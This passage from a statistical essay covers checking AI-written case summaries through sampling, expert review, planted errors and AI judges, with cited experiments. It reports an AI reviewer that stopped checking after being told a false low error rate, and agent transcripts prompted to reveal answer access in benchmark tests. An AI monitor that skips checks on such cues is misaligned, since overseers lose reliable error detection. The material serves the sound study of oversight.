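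A very small sample may miss even a large change. In a comment on his article *The Truth About Acceptance Sampling, Part 1*, Wheeler (2014) describes a plant that made 72,000 pieces every half hour and accepted or rejected them all after inspecting six. If one piece in ten were faulty, a sample of six would contain no faulty pieces 53% of the time. Wheeler thinks it is better to know what happened while a batch was being made. For AI output, this could mean recording which model and instructions produced each summary, so that experts know when to look for a change.

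The cost of a missed error is often as uncertain as the error rate. Baudin thinks damage to a company's reputation is usually the largest part of that cost and the hardest to estimate. Puntel warns that analysts without good data may overestimate the cost, which usually leads to full inspection.

Lijo avoids this problem by calculating how large the loss from an error would have to be to change the decision. In an earlier experiment, consultants did a task that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 did it badly. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. With GPT-4 and some guidance on using it, they took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 0.245 wrong answers, so it saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. An organisation may find it easier to judge whether its errors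 take longer than that to correct than to give an exact figure.

### How long to check one document

Deming's rule treats a review as a single step with a fixed price. In practice, a reviewer can also decide how long to spend on a document. Lijo, an independent researcher, modelled this choice. A share q of the AI's drafts contain an error. If there is one, a reviewer needs 5 minutes on average to find it and 10 minutes to repair it, and it costs 600 minutes of someone's time later if the reviewer misses it. The chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is

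s = 1 − e^(−V/5).

The reviewer chooses V to minimise the expected total time,

V + q × [10s + 600(1 − s)].

Finding an error saves 590 minutes. At the start of a check, each minute of checking saves an expected q × 590/5, or 118q, minutes later. Checking therefore saves time overall only if q is greater than 1/118, or 0.85%. If it is, the reviewer should stop once the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error has fallen to 0.85%, which happens after 5 × ln(q/0.0085) minutes.

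| Share of drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of documents released with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

The last column shows that as the AI's error rate falls from 30% to 1%, reviewers save time but the released documents get no better. An organisation could release fewer errors by making them quicker to find, for example by having the AI link every statement in a summary to a line in the transcript.

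An organisation that wants to stop checking has to show that the error rate is below 0.85%. Under a zero-error plan at 95% confidence, that takes about 352 clean reviews and costs $21,120.

Trusting the AI too much is expensive in this model. A reviewer who believes the error rate is ten times lower than it is can save about 12 minutes per document, but the extra missed errors make the total cost 33.5 minutes higher than it should be. A reviewer who believes the rate is ten times higher than it is wastes only about 7 minutes. (These figures apply when the true error rate is above 8.5%.)

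The exact formulas assume that the chance of finding an error stays constant during checking, which may not be true for omissions. A reviewer who doesn't know which fact is missing could reread a summary for an hour without noticing. When Lijo tried other search patterns, the formula for the best checking time no longer held, but reviewers who trusted the AI too much still never checked for longer or let fewer errors through.

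### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the model in 540 sessions with AI agents, which together would have cost less than $10 at list prices. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short financial briefs containing nine figures about three companies. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the briefs were faulty.

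When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it followed an all-or-none rule like Deming's in 96% of 120 reviews, looking up either nothing or all nine lines. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three quarters of the reviews, and at 10% or more it always checked everything. Partial checks would have been slightly better near the break-even rate. When Lijo limited the reviewer to one lookup, it still caught 32% of the planted errors, because it was good at guessing which line to check. At an error rate of 5%, a single lookup would have saved about four minutes per brief compared with a full check.

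Lijo then gave the reviewer a false error rate. Of 40 briefs, 12 contained a wrong figure, a rate of 30%. When given the true rate, the reviewer caught all 12. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews and missed 9 of the 12 errors, so 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The false rate saved an average of 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes per brief to missed errors.

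A warning to treat claims about the AI's record as unverified hardly helped, and 17.5% of the briefs still went out with a wrong figure. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then looked up nothing. The problem was entirely a lack of checking, since the reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that revealed it.

This was a small test of one model that was given the exact costs of checks and errors, and human reviewers may behave differently. But the result suggests that an organisation should be careful about what it tells an AI reviewer. If the reviewer is told that last month's error rate was low, it could stop checking just when a new version of the model it reviews has made the rate much worse.

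The experiment also included a case where review was unnecessary. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, wrote 20 briefs, and Sonnet checked every line and found nothing to correct. This cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs without a reviewer, and took 3.2 times as long. Haiku made no errors of its own in 140 briefs across the whole experiment. If those briefs are independent, its error rate was below 2.1% with 95% confidence, less than half the break-even rate of 4.5%. That bound is somewhat too low, because the 140 briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings.

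## Experiments on how many errors reviewers catch

Lijo's AI reviewer could check every figure in a brief, but case summaries don't come with a list of things to check. Experts can read a whole summary and still miss an error, or they can object to something that is correct. Both mistakes change what the organisation can conclude from a sample.

### Correcting for missed errors and false alarms

A reviewer's *sensitivity*, Se, is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags. If a share p of the batch is faulty, a randomly chosen summary has a probability of p × Se of containing an error that the reviewer notices. The bound from n clean reviews then comes from

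(1 − p × Se)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/(n × Se).

If experts catch only half of the errors, 299 reviews that find no errors support an upper bound of 2% on the error rate, instead of 1%. Restoring the 1% bound takes 598 such reviews, which cost $35,880.

False alarms make a batch look worse than it is. *Specificity*, Sp, is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer passes, so the reviewer wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of them. Real errors and false alarms together give

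flagged share = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp).

Solving this for p gives the standard correction:

p = (flagged share + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the invented batch, whose overall error rate is 4.1%, reviewers with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 7.7% of the summaries, and more than half of those flags would be false alarms. The correction brings the estimate back to 4.1%.

Correcting the flagged rate for reviewers' mistakes works badly when errors are rare. Suppose reviewers look only for serious errors, which affect 0.1% of summaries. If they catch 70% of these and wrongly flag 0.5% of sound summaries, they flag about 0.57% of all summaries. If the organisation believes they wrongly flag 1% of sound summaries, the correction formula gives an error rate of −0.6%, which is impossible. False alarms also cause a zero-error plan, which accepts a batch only if reviewers flag nothing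 in the sample, to reject good batches. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of sound summaries, a perfect batch has only a 5% chance of passing 299 reviews.

The usual solution is to have a second expert confirm every flag. This removes most false alarms, but the second expert sometimes dismisses a real error, so the procedure catches a smaller share of the real errors.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) adjusts its sample sizes for the flaws that reviewers miss. The reviewers examined transcripts, the step-by-step records of AI agents taking a test, for flaws in the test itself, such as an answer that the agent could simply look up. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of transcripts contain a flaw, a perfect reviewer must find no flaws in 59 transcripts. A reviewer who catches 80% of flawed transcripts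 needs about 75, and one who catches 50% needs 119. For a limit of 2.5%, the reviewer who catches 50% needs 239 transcripts, not the 199 given in the paper, which is the number for a 3% limit.

These plans assume that someone verifies every flag and that the guess about sensitivity is right. Mohl and colleagues considered 50% a cautious guess for their AI reviewers, but the measured sensitivity ranged from 17% to 93%. At 17% sensitivity, 119 clean transcripts would support a bound no tighter than about 15%.

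Measuring sensitivity was the most demanding part of the study's plan, because a useful estimate requires about 100 confirmed errors. The study fell short of that number even though it oversampled transcripts that the AI had flagged. In the invented batch, where one summary in 1,000 has a serious error, experts would have to read about 100,000 summaries to find 100 such errors. That is two months' output, and reading it would cost $6 million.

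### Why reviewers miss more when errors are rare

A reviewer's sensitivity can depend on how common errors are. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to screen artificial images of baggage. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

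Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect among radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists. They added them slowly enough that the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing an inserted case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory, where half showed cancer.

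The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers and the other eight by at least one. Their false alarm rate was lower in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. But Evans and colleagues point out that, if anything, we should expect radiologists to try harder when they believe the patients are real.

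Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from harmless objects hardly changes. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The true effect may be smaller than their average, because small studies reported larger effects, a common sign that journals favor striking results. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

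It is uncertain how much of this applies to reading documents. A radiologist in the laboratory session spent less than two minutes on each case and knew what a cancer looks like, while an expert checking a summary spends half an hour comparing two texts and doesn't know what form an error will take. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined put targets in 2% to 5% of images, whereas serious errors affect 0.1% of the invented summaries.

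The effect was also stronger when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. Experts who review summaries seldom learn what they missed, which might make them less prone to the effect. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and broadened a category as its members became rarer. A reviewer who sees few serious errors might similarly start to grade minor ones as serious.

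The low-prevalence effect seems likely to occur in document review too, though its size may differ. It appears among professionals, and Lijo's AI reviewer also made about seven fewer lookups per brief when told that errors were rare. If the effect does occur, an organisation will overestimate how much its AI has improved. Suppose the true error rate falls from 10% to 1% and the reviewers' sensitivity drops from 90% to 70%. The share of summaries in which they find an error then falls from 9% to 0.7%, which is almost thirteenfold, while the true error rate has fallen tenfold.

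### Professionals checking AI drafts

Physicians have missed most of the errors in AI drafts even when errors were common. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply. Four of the replies contained errors. The experimenters checked whether the physicians removed the errors before "sending" the replies (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*). The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

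At that sensitivity, 299 clean reviews would support a bound of 3% to 4% instead of 1%. The rarity of errors can't explain the low sensitivity, since 22% of the drafts were faulty. The experiment was a small simulation with only four faulty drafts, and the physicians' task was to answer patients, not to audit an AI. An expert whose only job is to find errors, with half an hour for each document, should do better. The physicians' position was closer to that of a caseworker who receives a summary and has to get on with the case, so the result suggests that such users shouldn't be counted as a reliable second check.

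Reviewers have done much better with notes that speech-recognition software produces from clinicians' dictation. *For the record* cites figures in which human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors were very common, and a misheard word often produces a sentence that makes no sense, but a language model's mistakes usually read as smoothly as the rest of the text.

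The evidence on omissions is mixed. *For the record* warns that they may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. But the physicians in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors. AI reviewers seem particularly weak at catching omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the seven errors that every AI system missed were all omissions.

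### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure its own reviewers' sensitivity by mixing summaries with known errors into their normal work and counting how many they catch. Airports already do this with a system that projects a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain. Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals could use their method of inserting mammograms in a similar way.

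Suppose the invented organisation plants 100 faulty summaries and its experts catch 80. The 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity is about 71% to 87%. If the organisation uses the lower end to be safe, 299 clean reviews of ordinary summaries support an upper bound of 1.4% on the share that are faulty. Either the sensitivity estimate or the sample could be misleading, so the combined confidence is at least 92.5% rather than 95%. Reviewing the planted summaries costs $6,000, not including the work of preparing them. The organisation also has to remove them before anyone uses them in a decision.

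Planting all 100 faulty items in one month would make a quarter of what the experts read faulty. They would probably become more alert, as the radiologists did in the laboratory, and the organisation would overestimate their normal sensitivity. Planting three a month would keep the share near 1%, but reaching 100 would take almost three years.

Planted errors can also improve reviewers' performance, though perhaps only for the kinds of error the organisation plants. Becker and colleagues asked students to find a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, of which 10% contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T, and showed the students where it was after each answer, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms.

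When the students had to look for either a T or an O, they improved only on letters that appeared in the extra displays. Finding letters on a screen is very different from reviewing case files, but the result suggests that planting wrong dates might make reviewers better at noticing wrong dates and no better at noticing a missing death threat. The measured sensitivity would then apply only to wrong dates.

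Other experiments give less reason to expect that inserting test cases improves detection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that concentrated bursts of frequent targets increased false alarms as well as detections. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases gave no higher sensitivity than having two people screen each image. Even if test cases don't raise sensitivity, they still provide a way to measure it.

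The measurement is accurate only if reviewers catch planted errors as often as real ones, and planted errors may be much easier to see. Mohl and colleagues created transcripts by telling the agent to reveal that it had access to the answer. Their AI reviewers almost always flagged these. In ordinary transcripts, the same reviewers caught only about half of the cases that people had identified. An organisation that relied on the planted cases would have assumed nearly perfect sensitivity and reported a bound half as high as it should be. Litvak cautions that nobody knows how the errors planted in the psychology papers compare with those in real papers.

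Reusing errors that experts have caught before doesn't solve this problem, because it leaves out the errors that experts miss. Evans and colleagues partly avoided it by including some older mammograms that radiologists had read as normal but that showed visible cancer in hindsight. The organisation could do the same with summaries that passed review but later turned out to be faulty, for example during an appeal.

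Two experts can also estimate sensitivity without planted errors by reading the same summaries independently and comparing the errors they find. Suppose the first finds 20 real errors and the second finds 15, with 12 in common. The first caught 12 of the second's 15, which suggests a sensitivity of 80%, and the second caught 12 of the first's 20, or 60%. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25 errors. Together the experts found 23 different errors, so about two remain undetected. If some errors are hard for everyone, though, the experts will tend to miss the same ones, and the true number of missed errors will be higher than this estimate. Each expert must also read enough summaries to find a fair number of errors, so the method suits minor errors better than serious ones.

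### When experts disagree about what counts as an error

All these calculations assume that an output is either faulty or sound, but experts often disagree about which it is, even in mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. The computer can confirm that a translation is well formed but not that it means the same as the original, so three reviewers independently judged 59 cases from one system. Any two reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the cases, depending on the pair.

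One dispute concerned a translation that stated one property of a function outright and left another implicit in the type of function it used. Two reviewers rejected the translation and one accepted it. An automatic screen had approved 46 of the translations, including this one, and the majority of reviewers judged 2 of the 46 wrong. If the majority had accepted the disputed translation, the measured error rate among approved translations would have been 2.2% instead of 4.3%.

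People can also agree that something is a mistake but disagree about how much it matters. *To Err Is Human* (2025) examined 263 mistakes in published AI papers that human researchers had confirmed. The researchers rated 86 of them substantive and an AI checker rated 76 substantive, but only 62 were on both lists. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* cites a study in which expert evaluators agreed only moderately with each other on the type of an AI's error and on its clinical risk. If a sampling plan allows no serious errors, one disagreement about an error's severity can decide whether the organisation accepts all 50,000 summaries.

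A larger sample doesn't reduce differences in how strictly reviewers judge. Suppose a strict expert would send back 6% of the summaries in a batch and a lenient one 2%. With 299 reviews and an error rate of about 4%, the margin of error from sampling is roughly 2 percentage points either way. Four times as many reviews would halve that margin, but the two experts would still be 4 points apart. A report that gives only the sampling margin leaves out a difference between reviewers that is at least as large.

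Reviewing only the failed summaries a second time can bias the failure rate, because the second review can only lower it. If the summaries that the Home Office's specialists reviewed twice all came from the 203 they had checked, counting only the 30 that failed again would lower the rate from 22% to about 15%. To find errors that the first reviewer missed, the second reviewer also needs a random sample of the summaries that passed, and shouldn't know which ones passed.

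The invented organisation can reduce disagreement by writing down its grading rule before the reviews begin. For instance, it might grade an omission as serious if the missing fact could have led a competent caseworker to a different decision. Some borderline cases will remain, and the organisation can report the error rate with and without them. To compare two AI suppliers, it should have the same experts grade both suppliers' summaries without knowing which supplier wrote which. Otherwise one supplier could score better because its summaries went to a more lenient reader.

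## Using an AI judge to make expert reviews go further

An AI judge, a model that scores or flags other models' outputs, could read all 50,000 summaries in the invented batch for $5,000, or 10 cents each. Expert review of the whole batch would cost $3 million. The judge would miss some errors and raise some false alarms, and the organisation wouldn't know in advance how many. But if experts review a random sample of the same batch, the organisation can compare their verdicts with the judge's and correct the judge's results.

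### Correcting the judge with a random sample

Statisticians call this design two-stage sampling. The judge scores every summary, a computer picks some at random, and experts review those. The simplest estimate of the batch's error rate is

judge's rate in the whole batch + (experts' rate in the sample − judge's rate in the sample).

The part in brackets measures the judge's bias. When the cheap scores come from a machine-learning model, the method is usually called *prediction-powered inference*. The principle is much older. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1970 design by Tenenbein that used a cheap, fallible classifier on a large sample and an exact one on part of it.

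Suppose the judge catches 80% of errors of every grade and wrongly flags 5% of sound summaries. It then flags 8.1% of the invented batch, about twice the true error rate of 4.1%. Experts read 300 random summaries and find errors in 15, or 5%. The judge flagged 27 of the same 300, or 9%. The judge's rate in the sample is 4 points too high, so subtracting 4 points from its 8.1% rate for the whole batch gives an estimated error rate of 4.1%.

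The same calculation can start from the experts' result:

experts' rate + (judge's rate in the whole batch − judge's rate in the sample).

The judge flagged a slightly larger share of the sample than of the batch, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than the batch, so the experts' estimate of 5% should be lowered a little. The size of the reduction depends on the judge. More than half of this judge's flags are false alarms, and applying the full adjustment would on average make the estimate less precise than the experts' sample alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show how to calculate the best fraction of the adjustment to apply. Here it is about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 4.6%. Using the best fraction keeps a poor judge from making the estimate less precise, and the fraction is zero if the judge is useless.

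Kim uses a more general version, in which experts can review some kinds of output more often than others. Each reviewed item then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of review, as in Shekhar and colleagues' audits of accounts. The estimate is valid even if the judge predicts the experts badly, because the organisation sets the chances of review and so knows them exactly.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested such a method in simulations where the judges were all biased in the same direction, where their errors had a correlation of 0.82 instead of 0.16, or where they all failed together on about 8% of the items. The statistical guarantee held in each case because it depends on the random expert reviews. The quality of the judges affected only how many reviews the method needed. The guarantee also holds no matter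 when the reviewers decide to stop, as with the sequential tests described earlier.

### How many reviews the judge saves

The saving depends on R², the share of the variance in experts' ratings that the judge's ratings explain. Suppose an organisation wants the precision that n* expert reviews would give on their own. If the judge rates N outputs and experts review n of them at random, Kim finds that the organisation needs

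1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (N/n − 1) × (1 − R²)].

For the precision of 200 expert reviews, with a judge that explains 70% of the variance, the formula gives these numbers.

| Outputs the judge rates | Expert reviews needed | Cost of the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | $12,000 |
| 400 | 93 | $5,580 |
| 2,000 | 65 | $3,900 |
| 50,000 | 61 | $3,660 |

The number of expert reviews can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here, however many outputs the judge rates, because only expert reviews can measure the remaining 30% of the variance. Extra AI ratings barely help when the judge is weak. If R² is 0.1 and the target is the precision of 100 expert reviews alone, doubling the AI ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the expert reviews needed only from 95 to 92.

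An organisation has to estimate R² from a pilot study before using the formula. If the pilot estimate is 0.70 and the true figure is 0.50, the 65 reviews are equivalent to about 126 reviews instead of 200. The formula also works better for ratings on a scale than for rare faults. In the invented batch, 65 summaries would contain only two or three errors of any grade, too few to measure a judge's bias well.

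Judges can also be good at one kind of question and bad at another. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and a model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, where 1 is perfect agreement. Sending experts more of the kinds of items that the judge rates less accurately saves some reviews, but not many. The saving reaches 12.9% when R² is 0.8 for one group of items and 0.1 for the other, but is just over 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

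An R² of 0.70 is hard to reach for yes-or-no verdicts. Dorner and colleagues proved that, with uniform random sampling, no unbiased method can reduce the number of expert reviews needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − R²). They also proved that R² is at most 0.5 if the judge is correct no more often than the model it judges, so such a judge can at best halve the number of expert reviews.

A judge's agreement with people is a poor guide to how many reviews it will save, although developers often cite high agreement to justify using one. In the invented batch, 95.9% of the summaries are sound, so a judge can save more than half of the reviews only if it agrees with the experts on more than 95.9% of the summaries. A program that passed every summary without reading it would reach 95.9% agreement and save no reviews.

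The limit on savings rises as the judge improves. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges could save up to three quarters of the reviews. But when Dorner and colleagues tested judges on multiple-choice questions and comparisons of chatbot answers, even the best possible saving with yes-or-no verdicts stayed below half, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the saving somewhat. The tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and an organisation could now have a far stronger model judge the output of a cheap one, but the proof applies to any pair of models.

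An AI judge can save more expert reviews where checking is much easier than doing the task. That probably isn't true of case summaries, because looking for omissions takes most of the work of writing the summary. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly finds that a judge's results, once corrected for its sensitivity and specificity, are more precise than human reviews alone only for some combinations of those two values and the true rate.

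### Finding rare errors and counting them

Serious errors affect 0.1% of the invented batch. Consider a very good judge that catches 90% of them and passes 99% of the other summaries. If p is the error rate, Se the sensitivity and F the share of summaries that the judge flags, the formula of Dorner and colleagues is

R² = p/(1 − p) × (Se − F)² / (F × (1 − F)).

Here F is 1.09% and R² is about 0.07. An organisation that wanted the precision of 1,000 expert reviews would still need about 927, so the judge saves very few reviews. This is because false alarms outnumber real errors by eleven to one, so the number of flags depends mostly on false alarms.

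The same judge is excellent at sorting the batch.

| Judge's verdict | Summaries | Serious errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 545 | 45 | 8.3% |
| Not flagged | 49,455 | 5 | 0.01% |

Experts can read all 545 flagged summaries for $32,700 and prevent up to $900,000 of harm. A random sample of the same size would contain about 0.5 serious errors on average.

The organisation can't find out how many serious errors remain without a lot of expert review. A random sample of 299 unflagged summaries has a 3% chance of including any of the five that the judge missed. Even if experts found no errors in the sample, there could be almost 500 among the unflagged summaries, so on this evidence the judge might have caught 45 serious errors out of 50 or 45 out of 540. To be fairly sure of finding even one of the five, experts would have to read almost half of the unflagged summaries.

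The disastrous summary is even harder to deal with. If the judge has a 90% chance of flagging that one too, the unflagged summaries still carry an average loss of $5 million, or about $100 each. A review costs $60, so by Deming's rule the experts should still read everything. They could skip the unflagged summaries only if the judge caught at least 94% of disastrous errors, and nobody can measure that rate for an error that occurs once a month.

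Checking only the items a model flags can be misleading, because it doesn't show what the model missed. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a small language model to decide which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings offered remote work. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs, but a check of only the flagged postings would have made it look accurate. It flagged less than 1% of the jobs not labelled remote, and most of those turned out to be remote jobs that the employer had mislabelled.

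The misses also followed a pattern. The model detected remote work when a short posting mentioned it at the top, and missed it when a long posting mentioned it once. Long postings tended to be for better-paid jobs, so the jobs it missed paid about 8% more than similar ones it caught. A judge of case summaries could easily miss errors in the same way, mostly in long, complicated files where a mistake does more harm. Farahat recommends reading both flagged and unflagged items, and sampling the unflagged ones most heavily where misses are likely. Even so, each posting read in the largest unflagged group could represent 300 postings, so finding a single missed case there changed the estimate a good deal.

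### Deciding item by item whether to ask an expert

Ham and colleagues developed SCALE, a more selective method for organisations that only want to accept or reject a batch. For each item, it chooses whether to ask the judge, go straight to an expert, or ask an expert after seeing the judge's verdict. Like Wald's sequential test, it stops once the evidence clearly favours one of two error rates.

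This can save money because an expert's time is worth much more on a summary that the judge has flagged. In Wald's test with error rates of 1% and 5%, an expert's clean review multiplies the ratio by 0.96 and an error multiplies it by 5. If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity passes a summary, the ratio is also multiplied by about 0.96, so asking an expert about that summary would add almost nothing. A flag multiplies the ratio by only 1.6, because it may well be a false alarm. An expert's review of the flagged summary changes that factor to 5 if it confirms the error, or to 0.96 if it finds none.

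Ham and colleagues simulated SCALE with expert review at a range of prices. It cost up to 36% less than the cheaper of two simple policies, using only experts or using only the judge. The saving reached 39% when they demanded smaller risks of a wrong decision. It was largest at intermediate prices, because when experts are cheap it makes sense to ask only them, and when they are extremely expensive SCALE relies almost entirely on the judge.

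These savings require a good estimate of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, because its verdicts count as evidence even when no expert reviews them. In the example, if the judge's sensitivity is actually 40% rather than 90%, each pass provides less than half the evidence the organisation assumes, and a bad batch could get through. Ham and colleagues therefore have experts and the judge both rate a pilot sample first, and add a margin for uncertainty in the result. If serious errors occur in 0.1% of items, such a pilot would contain hardly any from which to estimate the judge's sensitivity.

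### Choosing what to correct first

To correct faulty outputs before they reach anyone, experts can start with those an AI judge rates riskiest. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, tried this on translations that few people can check, from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. Three language models each translated 15,493 passages, and a panel of three stronger models scored 3,000 of the translations without seeing a human translation. The 10% with the worst scores contained 81.6% of the major errors.

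This figure is less reliable than it looks, because the "major error" labels came from the same three models that did the scoring, though they could consult a published human translation when labelling. If all three misread a difficult construction, they could give the translation a good score and then label it as valid. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 items as a check, and the panel's scores were still the best of the signals tested. A panel of models about as capable as the translators did clearly worse.

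Signals that take less computing, such as how unusual the words in a passage were, missed more major errors. Metzger first ranked all 46,479 translations by a risk score built from such signals. Outside the 500 riskiest translations, the rate of major errors ranged from 1.4% to 4.6% across risk groups and was 1.8% in the lowest-risk group. An expert who read only the riskiest fifth of the ranking would have found about 40% of all major errors.

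The riskiest output is also not always the best one to review first. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank each item by

chance of an error × how easily a reviewer can fix it × harm / cost of review.

For example, an expert with time to read only one summary should choose one with a 20% chance of a $20,000 error over one with a 60% chance of a $50 error. The $50 error is more likely, but leaving that summary unread costs $30 on average, compared with $4,000 for the other.

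Park and colleagues compared the two rankings on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk and ranking by review value both left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, the lowest share possible with 144 reviews. But ranking by risk picked only about 43 errors that a reviewer could repair from the available evidence, while ranking by review value picked about 102. After review, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained wrong under ranking by risk, compared with 71.6% under ranking by review value.

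The benchmark was artificial, and the researchers set the rules for which errors a reviewer could repair. The ranking favoured easy repairs such as wrong numbers, and in one set of results it left unreviewed every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence. Measured by severity, the remaining errors were worse than under the simple ranking by risk. This ranking would work badly for case summaries, because an expert who finds that a summary has badly misunderstood an interview can stop anyone from using it, even if repairing it would take hours. The benchmark's scoring did not include that benefit.

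### Passing outputs without review

So far the judge has helped to decide what experts read. An organisation may also want to release the outputs that the judge considers safest without any review, and it then needs evidence that this group really is good enough. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, worked out a procedure for card payments and similar transactions, where a program gives each one a fraud score:

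1. People audit a random share of all transactions, including those that the program would approve automatically.
2. For each range of low scores, the audits give an upper limit on the share that is fraudulent.
3. The organisation adds an allowance for how much that share may have changed since the audits.
4. The program approves the widest range for which the total stays below a limit set in advance. People review the rest, unless the audits support blocking the highest scores automatically.

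On one day in the test data, Deng could draw on 6,643 earlier audits of low-scoring payments, and 85 of those payments (1.3%) had turned out to be fraudulent. The upper limit of that estimate was 1.9%, just below the allowed 2%, so the program approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. People reviewed the other 490 and audited 308 of those approved, so they handled 24% of the day's payments. The labels later showed that 1.5% of the approved payments were fraudulent.

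Auditing more can reduce the total amount of human review. On this dataset of online payments, people reviewed 27.0% of all payments at an audit rate of 5%, 23.2% at 10%, 29.5% at 20% and 37.6% at 30%. At 5% there was too little evidence to approve many payments automatically, and above 10% the audits took more time than they saved. The best rate depends on the data, and was 20% on two other datasets when audit results were available immediately. These were simulations on past records with known labels, so they didn't include mistakes by the auditors.

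The allowance for change is the weakest part, and Deng proved that no procedure of this kind can do without one. Two situations can have identical past audits and identical scores today, even though every payment the program approves today is honest in one and fraudulent in the other. The organisation makes the same decision in both because its records are the same. The records therefore cannot guarantee a limit on today's error rate, and the organisation has to assume something about how fast the rate can change.

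In the example above, the audits were 15 days old on average and the upper limit was only 0.094 percentage points below the allowed 2%, so the program could approve that range of scores only if the organisation assumed that the fraud rate rose by no more than about 0.006 points a day. With no allowance for change, Deng could automate 84% of decisions on this dataset. The share fell to 53% with an allowance of 0.02 points a day, to 5% with 0.05 points, and to zero with 0.1 points. In one stress test, the procedure approved an unsafe range up to 61% of the time when the allowance was half the true change, compared with 4% when the allowance was correct.

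An organisation that samples the current batch before releasing it does not face this problem, because it isn't relying on old evidence. The invented organisation faces it when it uses earlier months' reviews to release new summaries unread. Suppose it wants to show that fewer than 0.3% of the summaries the judge rates safest contain a serious error, which is the rate below which review is no longer worthwhile. If the rate has not changed since those reviews, this takes 998 reviews that find no serious error. If the rate may have risen by 0.1 percentage points, it takes 1,497, and if it may have risen by 0.3 points, no number is enough.

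Fraud patterns may shift gradually, but a summarising model can change overnight when its supplier updates it. A daily allowance makes little sense for such a sudden change, so it would be safer to discard the old audits after every update and start again. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, likewise treats statistical acceptance as an option only while the generating model's configuration stays fixed.

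### AI auditors on labelled logs

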